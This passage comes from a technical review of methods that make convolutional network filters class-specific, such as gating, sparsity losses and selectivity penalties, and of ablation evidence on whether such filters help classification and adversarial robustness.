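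*PICNN* samples the row using the network's own predicted class probabilities. Choosing the row by the correct label would cause the label leakage described earlier, because the network could infer the label from which filters were on. Early in training, the sampled row is often for the wrong class and so reveals little about the label. It matches the true class more often as the predictions improve, but by then the network has had to recognise the class from the image.

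These are the results for ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Classes | All filters, ordinary | All filters, PICNN | Only the class's filters, PICNN | Without the class's filters, PICNN | MIS, ordinary | MIS, PICNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% | 0.191 | 0.243 |
| PASCAL VOC Part | 6 | 78.2% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 63.9% | 0.203 | 0.246 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.3% | 65.7% | 0.148 | 0.224 |
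| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.5% | 72.4% | 70.7% | 13.1% | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 61.9% | 55.5% | 51.4% | 8.2% | 0.010 | 0.017 |

The MIS rose on every dataset, and all the scores were below the maximum possible for their number of classes, unlike Liang and colleagues' scores on ImageNet. The drop in accuracy was negligible with ten classes or fewer, but it was 3.1 points with 100 classes and 6.4 points with 200.

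The high accuracy with only the class's filters is weak evidence, because the choice of filters already contains information about the class, whether it comes from the label or from the network's own prediction. Removing the class's filters is a better test, and the results are mixed. On PASCAL VOC Part and STL-10, the network still classified almost two thirds of the images correctly without them, only slightly fewer than the gated network did in the same comparison.

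*PICNN* also tried replacing its on/off switches with Gumbel-Softmax, a standard way of approximating a discrete choice. On CIFAR-10, the two versions were nearly identical in accuracy (95.0% and 95.1%), in accuracy with only the class's filters (94.6% and 94.8%) and in MIS (0.240 and 0.243). But with the class's filters removed, the Gumbel-Softmax version still reached 91.0%, while the version with switches fell to 33.3%. So neither a high MIS nor high accuracy with only the class's filters shows that a network depends on those filters, and ablation is needed to test that.

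### Setting a target for every filter

Padalkar and colleagues train filters so that "if-then" rules about which filters are on can replace the network's final layers. Converting an ordinary network's filter outputs to 0 or 1 discards information, so their training loss pushes the outputs towards those values.

Each class receives $K$ filters with a target of 1, and all other filters have a target of 0 for that class. To compare a filter with its target, the method calculates the L2 norm of its feature map and subtracts a threshold. If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of filter $j$'s norm over the training images, the threshold is

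$$t_j = 0.6\,\mu_j + 0.7\,\sigma_j.$$

The sigmoid function then converts the difference into a value between 0 and 1. For image $n$,

$$s_{nj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lVert f_{nj} \rVert - t_j)}}.$$

Binary cross-entropy penalises the distance between this value and the target $T_{nj}$. Averaged over $N$ images and $F$ filters, the sparsity loss is

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = -\frac{1}{NF}\sum_{n,j}\big[T_{nj}\ln s_{nj} + (1 - T_{nj})\ln(1 - s_{nj})\big],$$

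and the total loss is the usual cross-entropy plus five times this amount.

Suppose a filter has a mean norm of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, which puts its threshold at 9.5. An image that produces a norm of 12 gives a value of 0.92, and the penalty is 0.08 if the target is 1 and 2.6 if the target is 0. A norm of 7 gives a value of 0.08, and the penalty is 2.6 if the target is 1 and 0.08 if the target is 0.

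After training, Padalkar and colleagues round these values and pass the resulting table of zeros and ones to FOLD-SE-M, an algorithm that learns rules with exceptions. A new photograph goes through the convolutional layers, the rounding and then the rules. Padalkar and colleagues measure interpretability by the size of the rule set, meaning the total number of conditions in it.

They tested five training strategies on seven datasets, each time starting from a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet. VGG16 has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. Six of the datasets contain photographs of scenes, such as bathrooms and bedrooms, in two to ten classes. The seventh has 43 types of German traffic sign.

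- **TS1** trains for 50 epochs without the sparsity loss, gives each class the $K$ filters that respond to it most strongly, and trains for 50 more epochs with the loss.
- **TS2** also chooses filters by activation strength, but does so before training starts and applies the sparsity loss for all 100 epochs.
- **TS3** is like TS2 but assigns $K$ filters to each class at random.
- **TS4** also assigns them at random and drops the ordinary classification loss, leaving only the sparsity loss.
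- **TS5** is like TS3 but omits the thresholds.

The table gives averages over the seven datasets, with five runs on each. Fidelity is the share of test images for which the rules and the network predict the same class. The baseline is a network trained with Elite BackProp, so it already has a few dedicated filters per class.

| Training | Accuracy of the rules | Conditions in the rules | Accuracy of the network | Fidelity |
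|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 78% | 36 | 90% | 80% |
| TS1 | 77% | 30 | 90% | 79% |
| TS2 | 86% | 24 | 89% | 87% |
| TS3 | 87% | 17 | 90% | 87% |
| TS4 | 79% | 14 | 26% | 24% |
| TS5 | 61% | 12 | 81% | 60% |

With random assignment (TS3), the rules were nine points more accurate than the baseline's and had about half as many conditions. The networks were equally accurate, so the gain came from losing less accuracy in the conversion to rules. The TS3 rules were on average three points less accurate than the network, but the gap varied widely. The rules slightly outperformed the network on the sets with two or three scenes, but trailed it by ten points with five scenes and eight with ten.

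TS5 failed without thresholds, which confirms that they matter. A norm can't be negative, so without a threshold the sigmoid never goes below 0.5, and even a filter that doesn't activate at all misses its target of 0. On the ten-scene dataset, TS5's rules were right for only 8% of the images, slightly worse than guessing.

### Why random assignment works

TS3 has only a small and inconsistent advantage over TS2, whose rules were more accurate with five and ten scenes. A random choice of filters therefore did about as well as an informed one. Padalkar and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary training is a poor guide to which filters suit the sparsity loss. They explain TS1's weak results the same way, but TS1 also had only half as many epochs with the sparsity loss, so its results can't be attributed to the choice of filters alone.

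Another possible reason is that the classes' filters overlap. If each class were assigned five of the 512 filters at random, two classes would share none about 95% of the time. Choosing by activation strength could give similar classes many of the same filters, because the filters that respond most to bathrooms may also respond most to bedrooms. If all five were the same, the two classes would have identical targets, and the sparsity loss would do nothing to separate them. Padalkar and colleagues don't report how many filters the classes shared, a number that would test this explanation.

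VGG16 had already learned to classify ImageNet before the random assignment, so many of its filters presumably detected something other than what they were assigned. Training had to give these filters new roles, and it did so without lowering the network's average accuracy. Random assignment would be unremarkable in an untrained network, where filters have no established roles and swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change the output.

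If almost any filter can be trained to respond to bathrooms, finding a bathroom filter after training with fixed assignments shows what target the researcher chose, not how the network would otherwise have divided up the task. *PICNN* argues that fixed assignments perform worse because nobody knows in advance how many filters each class needs, but its experiments don't include a fixed assignment. Padalkar and colleagues' results suggest that which filters are assigned to a class, at least, matters little.

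The sparsity loss also amounts to a second classification loss. Its targets depend only on the class, so each of the $K$ filters for bathrooms is trained to detect whether the image shows a bathroom. In TS4, which trained without the ordinary loss, the network's own output was no better than guessing. The rules extracted from its filters were still 79% accurate on average, because the filters had learned the classes directly from the sparsity targets.

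A rule based on such filters may therefore explain very little. For example, a rule that identifies a stop sign because the stop-sign filter is active only restates the classification. For the traffic signs, TS3 produced 43 conditions for 43 classes, an average of one per class.

However, the filters may still reveal which part of the image mattered. Padalkar and colleagues looked at the filter that came first in the rules for each of three scenes, using the three images that activated it most. The bathroom filter responded to toilets and sinks, the bedroom filter to beds, and the kitchen filter to stoves and cabinets. This is more informative than the name of the class, but the loss doesn't encourage one filter to detect sinks and another to detect toilets, because all the filters for a class have the same targets. The targets also apply only to the last convolutional layer, so the filters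 in earlier layers could be as entangled as they would be without this loss.

### Sparsity without class targets

Other methods don't specify which images each filter should respond to. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (Wu, 2025) adds one step to a ResNet-18, just before the linear layer. For each image, this step keeps the four largest of the 512 pooled activations and sets the rest to zero. The network learns to predict physical properties of galaxies from their images, using measured values as labels, but the loss has no term that ties a filter to a type of galaxy.

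One of the properties is metallicity, the abundance of oxygen relative to hydrogen in a galaxy's gas. Using only two filters, the network predicted it with a typical error of about 22%, nearly the same as an ordinary convolutional network. From the galaxies that activate each filter most, Wu interprets one filter as responding most strongly to red, face-on galaxies with bright cores and the other to blue discs seen edge-on. The first filter raises the prediction and the second lowers it, so the whole prediction can be written as an equation with two terms.

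However, the two filters are active on 99.6% and 87.9% of the galaxies. The activations are extremely sparse per image, with at most four of 512 filters active, but these two filters are not sparse across images. They resemble code B from the second section, in which one filter fires for everything. In code B the filter always fires with the same strength, whereas here the strengths vary and carry the information. You could tell almost nothing about a particular galaxy from a list of its active filters, so an explanation has to include how active they are.

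Limiting the number of active filters therefore doesn't make them specific to anything. They become specific only if training also favors using different filters for different images.

### Why non-negative activations matter

One such reason is a loss that pushes the representations of different classes towards being orthogonal, which means having a dot product of zero. If $a_y$ and $a_{y'}$ are the rows of the class-filter table for two classes, their dot product is

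$$a_y \cdot a_{y'} = \sum_k a_{y,k}\, a_{y',k}.$$

When activations can't be negative, neither can any term in this sum, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. Each term is zero only if the filter's mean activation is zero for at least one of the two classes, and that mean is zero only if the filter doesn't respond to any image of that class. So if two class means are orthogonal, no filter responds to images from both classes.

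The conclusion fails if values can be negative. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal because the terms of their dot product, 1 and −1, sum to zero, yet both filters are active in both vectors.

Real class means are rarely exactly orthogonal, but a small dot product still limits how strongly two classes can share a filter. No single filter's term can exceed the whole sum, so if the dot product is $\delta$, the smaller of a filter's two class means can't exceed $\sqrt{\delta}$. For class means of length 1 with a cosine of 0.01, no filter can have a mean above 0.1 for both classes. In the invented tables from the first section, the aeroplane and cat rows have a cosine of 0.93 in the ordinary network and 0.10 in the sparse one. The aeroplane and ship rows of the sparse network have a cosine of 0.38, almost entirely because of the filter they share.

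Orthogonality doesn't require each class to use few filters, since two classes could each have hundreds of their own. When there are more classes than filters, as with 1,000 ImageNet classes and 512 filters, the classes can't all be orthogonal to each other.

ReLU already makes activations non-negative in ordinary convolutional networks, but the filters remain entangled. With non-negative activations, the terms in the dot products can't cancel, but the dot products can still be large. An ordinary classifier can work without small dot products because its linear layer can use negative weights to separate overlapping classes.

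Contrastive learning supplies the missing pressure. It trains a network without labels by making two altered copies of the same image, such as different crops, and teaching the network to give them similar features while giving unrelated images dissimilar ones. One version of the loss is

$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features for an image, $x^+$ is another copy of the same image, and $x^-$ is a copy of an independently chosen image. The second term pushes the dot products of unrelated images towards zero.

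*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) identifies rotation symmetry as the problem with ordinary contrastive learning. Rotating all the feature vectors together leaves every dot product, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so nothing in training favours the features that are easier to read. For example, if two unrelated images have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The loss is the same, but each feature now responds to both images.

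Wang and colleagues break the symmetry by applying ReLU to the features. This rules out the rotated pair, which contains a negative number, and unrelated images can then have a dot product of zero only if they activate different features. In their experiments, about 90% of the features were zero for each image, whereas ordinary contrastive learning produced almost no zeros. The images that activated a given feature were also more likely to belong to the same class, even though training used no labels. This is better evidence of a natural link between features and classes than a filter trained to match a label.

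Some of this sparsity was of little use. In one case, 86 of the 512 features were inactive on every image, which raises the count of zeros without making the remaining features more specific. A change to how gradients pass through ReLU reduced the problem on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worked less well than plain ReLU on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the loss has an optimal solution in which each feature corresponds to one hidden class. They assume that the two copies of an image behave like independent draws from the same hidden class, and that there are as many features as hidden classes. If each image belongs to only one hidden class, it activates exactly one feature. But the hidden classes needn't match the dataset's labels. They could be particular types of car, for example, so an ideal network could use many features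 for what a person would call one class.

### When each neuron represents one variable

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a related result for networks that do train on labels. Their theorem gives conditions under which each neuron represents exactly one of the hidden variables that generate the images, such as an object's size or the roundness of its shape.

- An image contains complete information about the hidden variables, which are never negative.
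- Each class is equally likely, and within a class the variables are independent and follow exponential distributions. Their means depend on the class, but the product of the means is the same for every class.
- The final layer has exactly as many neurons as there are hidden variables, and there are more classes than variables.
- Activations can't be negative, and their total variance within classes is fixed.
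- Training finds the best possible classifier and, among equally good ones, the one with the lowest energy, meaning the lowest average sum of squared activations.

The proof has three steps. Matching the true class probabilities forces the activations to be linear in the hidden variables, so $h(z) = Az$ for an invertible matrix $A$. Because neither the variables nor the activations can be negative, every entry of $A$ must be zero or positive. The energy is then

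$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h \rVert^2 = 2C + 2\sum_j \sum_{i<k} A_{ji}A_{jk}\,\mathbb{E}[r_i r_k],$$

where $C$ is the fixed variance and $r_i$ is the mean of variable $i$ in a given class, with the expectation taken over classes. As in the orthogonality argument, no term in the sum can be negative. The energy is lowest when every term is zero, which means that no neuron combines two variables. And since $A$ is invertible, each variable has its own neuron.

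A small example shows why the theorem needs non-negativity. Suppose two variables both have a mean of 1 in some class, and therefore also a variance of 1. If all neurons are scaled to this variance, one that copies a single variable has an energy of 2, one that adds the two has an energy of 3, and one that subtracts one variable from the other has a mean of zero and an energy of only 1. If negative activations were allowed, the energy constraint would favour this last mixture over the readable neuron that copies one variable.

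Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem with five hidden variables, five neurons and 100 classes, using weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, as the energy constraint. Without weight decay, only three of ten ReLU networks reached an average correlation of 0.90 between neurons and variables within a million training steps. With the strongest weight decay, all ten did. Even networks that allowed negative activations reached 0.97 at that setting, so non-negative activations weren't essential in this experiment, although they are part of the proof. Non-negative variables mattered much more, since flipping the sign of each variable at random half the time reduced the correlation from 0.99 to 0.05.

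The theorem supports the idea that one neuron can represent one variable, rather than one class. Neurons and classes can't be matched one to one when there are more classes than neurons, and the experiment used five neurons for 100 classes. The activations also aren't sparse in the sense of containing many zeros. An exponentially distributed variable is almost never exactly zero, so in the ideal network every neuron responds at least slightly to virtually every image, and its mean activation is above zero for every class.

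## Does a network need class-specific filters to classify well?

Training can make filters class-specific, but such filters may do little to help an ordinary network classify. Researchers have tested this by removing selective filters from trained networks and by changing how selective the filters become during training.

### Removing one filter at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They ablated one unit at a time and recorded how much the loss on the test images rose. If class-specific units were especially important, ablating the units with the highest class selectivity index would raise the loss most. On the digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so ablating a selective filter tended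 to raise the loss less than ablating an unselective one. The early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship.

Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. The five that did best on new images lost less accuracy when filters were removed than the five that did worst. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might harm a network, and that trying to understand networks through such units may be misleading.

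The way Morcos and colleagues measured damage may understate the importance of selective filters. A filter that responds to only one class already outputs zero for every other image, so setting it to zero affects only images of that class, while removing an unselective filter can do damage across all classes. On ImageNet, removing a filter that responds to only one class can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every image of that class. Morcos and colleagues measured the loss instead of accuracy, but averaging over all the classes reduces the measured damage in the same way.

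In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a single filter changed accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of scene, they removed a filter in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds. Accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, because a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the overall figure by just 0.06 points. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

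For more than half of the filters in that layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of these drops may be due to chance, because each class had only 200 test images and the researchers took the largest drop among 365 classes. But chance wouldn't explain why the waterfall filter mattered for waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Across the network, removing a more selective filter tended to lower accuracy more on the worst-affected class but less overall. The results of Morcos and colleagues are therefore compatible with selective filters being important to particular classes.

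The bed filter also shows the risk of naming a filter after a class. Several kinds of room contain beds, and removing the filter hurt the classification of youth hostels more than that of bedrooms. *Selectivity considered harmful* points out that the class affected by ablating a unit is not always the one the unit is selective for.

A class usually depends on several filters. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed filters from the last convolutional layer one at a time, starting with the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Accuracy on the class fell by an average of 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing filters at random made almost no difference. A small group of filters can therefore matter a great deal to one class in an ordinary network. These filters aren't necessarily the most active or the most selective, because the researchers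 chose them by how much their removal reduced accuracy.

Similar work in sound recognition, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), found 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in a general-purpose audio model. Switching them off affected classification more than switching off random neurons did. It also improved accuracy for country and pop, perhaps because the model had relied too heavily on those neurons.

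### Redundancy and removing many units

Single-filter ablations are hard to interpret if several filters do the same job. Suppose two aeroplane filters each add 3 to the aeroplane score of a photograph, and the next highest score, for "ship", is 2. Removing either filter leaves an aeroplane score of 3, so the network still classifies the photograph correctly. Removing both leaves 0, and the network classifies it as a ship. Tested one at a time, both filters seem unnecessary, although the network needs at least one of them to classify this photograph correctly.

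*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all. A unit in the last group could be useless or have a duplicate. To account for duplicates, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed units cumulatively from one end of a ranking. They ranked units by measures such as mutual information with the class, or how differently a unit behaves for one class than for images in general. They used fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over at least 35 networks for each dataset.

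Selectivity was again a poor guide to importance when all the units in a network were ranked together. In the networks for handwritten digits, removing the units with the least mutual information did more damage than removing units at random. But when each layer was ranked separately, the more selective and informative units were more important, at least in networks that use ReLU.

These results can both be true because selectivity and importance differ between layers. Here is an invented example with four units.

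| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Early | 0.1 | 5 points |
| B | Early | 0.2 | 6 points |
| C | Late | 0.7 | 1 point |
| D | Late | 0.8 | 2 points |

More selective units matter more within each layer, but across the whole network they matter less, because they are all in the late layer, where removing a single unit does little harm. Amjad and colleagues use this reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, to reconcile their findings with those of Morcos and colleagues. It doesn't fully reconcile them, because Morcos and colleagues also analysed each layer separately and found no positive relationship between selectivity and importance. The remaining difference might come from removing units in groups or from the type of network, since results from fully connected networks for small images may not hold for convolutional ones.

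*Selectivity considered harmful* describes a more basic limitation that applies even to a perfect ablation study. Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it, so any damage shows only that this network uses the unit. Another network might have learned to classify just as well without any unit like it. The same limitation applies to the test in which Liang and colleagues removed the aeroplane filters from their gated network.

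Retraining a network after an ablation would show whether it can learn to classify well without the removed parts. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) does this for individual weights, grouped by size. It lists the studies by Morcos and Zhou among its closest predecessors but doesn't test selective filters.

### Adding selectivity to the loss

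In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos avoid the problem by controlling how much selectivity a network learns in the first place. They calculate the class selectivity index of every filter, average it within each layer and then across layers, and call the result $\mu_{SI}$. The loss is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y, \hat{y}) - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

If $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training reduces selectivity, and a positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. The term covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective because each of its units scores one class. The results for each setting are averaged over 20 networks, which makes comparisons between settings much more reliable than they would be with one network each.

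These are the results of reducing selectivity. Some of the selectivity values are approximate because the paper gives them as ratios.

| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rises from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 to about 0.09 | No change |
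| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 to about 0.01 | Falls by about 2 points |
| Network similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to about 0.07 | Falls by 0.5 points |
| Network similar to VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.03 | Falls by about 1 point |

The ordinary networks weren't very selective to begin with. An index of 0.35 means that a filter's mean response to its best class is about 2.1 times its mean response to the others, and an index of 0.22 means about 1.6 times. At an index of 0.01, a filter responds almost equally to all the classes. ResNet-20 lost only about 2 points at that level, so it doesn't need filters that are selective on average, although it may still benefit from slight differences between classes.

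Increasing selectivity hurt accuracy much more. ResNet-18's accuracy fell significantly even at the lowest strength tested ($\alpha = 0.1$) and was down to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$. ResNet-20 had lost 5 points by $\alpha = 0.7$.

One possible reason for the collapse in accuracy was that the reward for selectivity had left some of ResNet-20's filters "dead", meaning that they no longer responded to any training image. A dead filter can't recover, because ReLU passes no gradient back to it. Leavitt and Morcos retrained the network with a "leaky" ReLU, which lets a fraction of each negative value through. This eliminated the dead filters, but accuracy still collapsed when selectivity increased.

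They also checked that the effect wasn't specific to their index by measuring precision on top images. Precision fell when they penalised selectivity and generally rose when they rewarded it, except in ResNet-20 at high positive strengths, where precision and the index moved together less consistently.

### Selectivity hidden in combinations of filters

A network could satisfy the penalty and still be selective by spreading its selectivity over several filters. Suppose filter A responds to aeroplanes with strength 1 and to ships with strength 0.8, while filter B does the reverse. Each filter has a selectivity index of 0.11 for these two classes. But if the next layer subtracts 0.8 times B from A, the result is 0.36 for aeroplanes and 0 for ships, which is perfectly selective.

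Leavitt and Morcos looked for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two networks by finding the combinations of units in each that are most strongly correlated. Reversible linear mixing of a network's units, as in the example, doesn't affect the result. If the penalty had only caused such mixing, penalised networks should have been as similar to ordinary networks as they were to each other. They were less similar at every penalty strength except the weakest one for ResNet-18. The penalty had therefore changed what the layers represented, but this comparison can't show that selectivity was what changed.

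In the other, more direct check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer's activations that produced the highest average selectivity. The rotated activations were more selective than the individual filters, but their selectivity fell as the penalty grew stronger. They call the result an upper bound and conclude that the penalty suppresses selectivity in general. However, the bound applies only to rotations, and other linear combinations might be more selective.

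In the last two convolutional layers, however, the search could recover almost the same selectivity at every strength of the penalty. This is unsurprising, because the linear layer can classify accurately only if combinations of the filters just before it separate the classes. The penalty seems to have made selectivity in these layers harder to see in single filters without removing much of it from the layer as a whole. The gate acts on the last convolutional layer, where a network may be able to do without class-specific filters but still needs class-related activations.

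### Selective filters that were not sparse

A filter can get a high selectivity index by being inactive on nearly every image, so rewarding selectivity might have lowered accuracy by leaving too few filters active. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos counted how many images produced a non-zero activation in each filter. In ResNet-20 at $\alpha = 0.7$, where accuracy had already fallen by 5 points, most filters were still active on more than 80% of the images. In ResNet-18, most filters were active on virtually all images at every value of $\alpha$, and sparse filters (those inactive on at least half the images) exceeded 10% only at $\alpha = 10$ or above.

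The reward made filters more selective without making most of them sparse, so the experiments are evidence only about class-related activations. They don't show whether a network would lose accuracy if each image activated fewer filters.

However, a non-zero count ignores how weak a response is. Suppose a filter has a mean activation of 1 for aeroplanes and 0.05 for each of the other nine classes in CIFAR-10. It could be active on every image, yet its selectivity index is 0.90, and its column in the class-filter table has a Hoyer index of 0.80, which is quite sparse. In a ResNet, values added by the shortcut could also keep a filter's output above zero on nearly all images. A threshold above zero, or an index that allows for small values, might have shown more sparsity in the selective networks.

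### Selective filters early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) ask why networks learn selective filters if they can do without them. They tracked selectivity in ResNet-50s over 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four main stages of the network. It then fell within a few epochs in the first three stages but stayed high in the last.

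In their ablations of the first three stages of a trained network, removing the most selective filters first did less damage than removing filters in random order, as the results of Morcos and colleagues would suggest. In the last stage it did more damage throughout training. Amjad and colleagues also found that selective units matter more when one removes many units from the same layer, so there is reasonable evidence that trained networks rely on selective filters near the output.

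To find out whether the early burst of selectivity matters, Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the first three stages with $\alpha = -20$. Applying the penalty from the start of training made the network significantly less accurate, but waiting at least one epoch left accuracy almost the same as without a penalty. They conclude that selectivity is essential to successful training, but mainly during the first epoch. They speculate that the network is close to linear at this point, so the later layers could use class information from the early ones as a crude shortcut.

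"Essential" may be too strong, because the penalty was severe. With $\alpha = -20$, a mean selectivity index of 0.35 would add 7 to the loss. A network that guesses among 1,000 equally likely classes has a cross-entropy of 6.9, so at the start of training the penalty could have been as large as the classification loss. Training may have gone badly because the network was mostly reducing selectivity instead of learning to recognise images. With $\alpha = -1$, a penalty from the start made little difference. When the researchers removed a strong penalty after the first few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't improve accuracy, and strong rewards made it much worse.

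### Why did the gate do so little harm?

Leavitt and Morcos found that extra selectivity quickly damages a network, yet the gate method appears to make filters class-specific at little cost. The conflict is sharpest for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which both groups used. The reward for selectivity cost it 5 points at $\alpha = 0.7$, while the gated network of Liang and colleagues was 0.23 points more accurate than their ordinary one. (The rerun in *PICNN* lost 12 points, but with quite different settings.)

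One difference is that the gate acts only on the last convolutional layer, where selective filters seem to be most useful, while the reward applied to every layer, including the first layers of ResNet-20, which have only 16 filters each. Early filters typically detect simple patterns that many classes share, such as edges, so forcing them to favour one class could easily harm classification.

But Leavitt and Morcos also tried changing selectivity in only the last three layers. They describe the results as qualitatively similar to changing it in every layer, although the results in their appendix are more mixed. Reducing selectivity in those layers improved ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point, and only at low strengths, while it made ResNet-20 less accurate. So late layers seem to benefit from the selectivity they learn on their own. Increasing it still hurt both networks immediately,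 so the difference in layers can't be the whole explanation.

The type of pressure is a more promising explanation. The reward increases with selectivity, whether or not that selectivity is useful. A filter that responds only to aeroplanes gets the maximum reward even if every other filter in the layer does the same, and only the ordinary classification loss discourages this. The gate's extra term is a classification loss, which is low only if the filters assigned to a class help to identify it. Ranadive and colleagues found some evidence of such an imbalance between classes. During the first few epochs, networks with altered selectivity in the early and middle layers predicted a narrower range of classes. But this happened whether selectivity was higher or lower than normal, so it isn't a specific effect of too much selectivity.

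The gate may also have put much less pressure on filters to be class-specific. It was active in only one of every three epochs, and no term in its loss directly penalised responses to the wrong class. The average filter in the gated ResNet-20 had about half the maximum possible mutual information with its best class. Liang and colleagues don't report the class selectivity index, so their network may have been less selective than the ones that lost accuracy in Leavitt and Morcos's experiments. Calculating the index for a gated network would be an easy way to check.

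The choice of measure could matter because selectivity and mutual information can move in opposite directions, as they do with batch normalisation. The gate raised mutual information on CIFAR-10, but that doesn't show that it raised the selectivity index.

The sharing of filters between classes is a less likely explanation, because the gate learned for CIFAR-10 allowed almost no sharing and the gated network still kept its accuracy. Some evidence does fit this explanation. The gate can allow sharing, whereas the selectivity index penalises it noticeably with the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 but hardly at all with the 200 of Tiny ImageNet. This would fit the greater harm that rewarding selectivity did to ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 than to ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, though the networks also differ in size.

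The results agree better when there are more classes. The gate lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet by about 1.9 points, and the rival method in *PICNN* lowered it by 6.4 points on Tiny ImageNet. On the same dataset, Leavitt and Morcos raised accuracy by 2 points by making filters less selective. A likely reason is that the last layer has room to reserve filters for each of ten classes, but not for each of several hundred. Nobody has tested this directly by varying the number of classes while keeping the network and the pressure on its filters the same.

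### Corrupted and adversarial images

Accuracy on ordinary test images is only one part of classifying well. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, used their penalty to study two kinds of altered image. Natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, degrade an image in ways that don't depend on the network. Adversarial changes are small pixel changes calculated to make a particular network fail.

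Lower selectivity made networks more robust to natural corruptions. On a corrupted version of Tiny ImageNet, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy by up to 4 points. Part of this gain reflects the network's better accuracy on clean images. Dividing the accuracy on corrupted images by the accuracy on clean ones adjusts for this, and lower selectivity still improved the resulting ratio for 12 of the 15 types of corruption. By the same measure, it helped ResNet-20 with 15 of 19 types on CIFAR-10.

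Networks with lower selectivity were, however, easier to fool with adversarial images. Small changes to their input also caused larger changes in their output. Leavitt and Morcos made the adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this in several steps. They suggest that spreading class information over many filters dilutes the effect of random damage, but also gives an attacker more directions in which to push the activations.

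Liang and colleagues also report a benefit against adversarial images, but they mostly tested detection. If an image of a cat is altered so that the network classifies it as a dog, the early layers should still respond as they would to a cat, and the late layers as they would to a dog. They expected class-related activations to make this mismatch more obvious. To test this, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to tell normal images from adversarial ones using the pooled activations of every convolutional layer in ResNet-20. The table gives its error rates, averaged over five runs. CW is the Carlini-Wagner attack, a third way of calculating adversarial changes.

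| Attack | Training images per class | Error, ordinary network | Error, gated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 500 | 4.76% | 4.50% |
| FGSM | 1,000 | 4.60% | 3.94% |
| FGSM | 2,000 | 4.15% | 3.84% |
| PGD | 500 | 5.03% | 4.52% |
| PGD | 1,000 | 6.20% | 3.95% |
| PGD | 2,000 | 4.08% | 3.25% |
| CW | 500 | 7.33% | 7.03% |
| CW | 1,000 | 6.76% | 6.18% |
| CW | 2,000 | 6.46% | 5.87% |

The gated network did better in all nine comparisons, but most of the differences are small. The test set came from 1,000 photographs, so the gap of 0.83 points for PGD with 2,000 training images is about 8 images, or 17 if the test used both the original and the altered version of each photograph. The error for PGD on the ordinary network rose by 1.17 points when the number of training images went from 500 to 1,000, then fell again. More training data should not make detection harder, so this rise is probably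 noise, and it is larger than eight of the nine differences between the networks. If all nine comparisons use the same two networks, they also aren't independent.

Liang and colleagues tested separately whether the gated network is harder to fool, which doesn't follow from better detection. They used two attacks that rely only on the network's predicted probabilities. One, which changes a single pixel, succeeded 14% of the time against the ordinary network and 2% against the gated one. The other, a local search, succeeded 15% and 2% of the time. These differences are much larger, but the paper doesn't give the number of images attacked. Liang and colleagues guess that the gate increased the distances within classes and reduced the distances between them. That would make attacks easier, so they may have meant the reverse.

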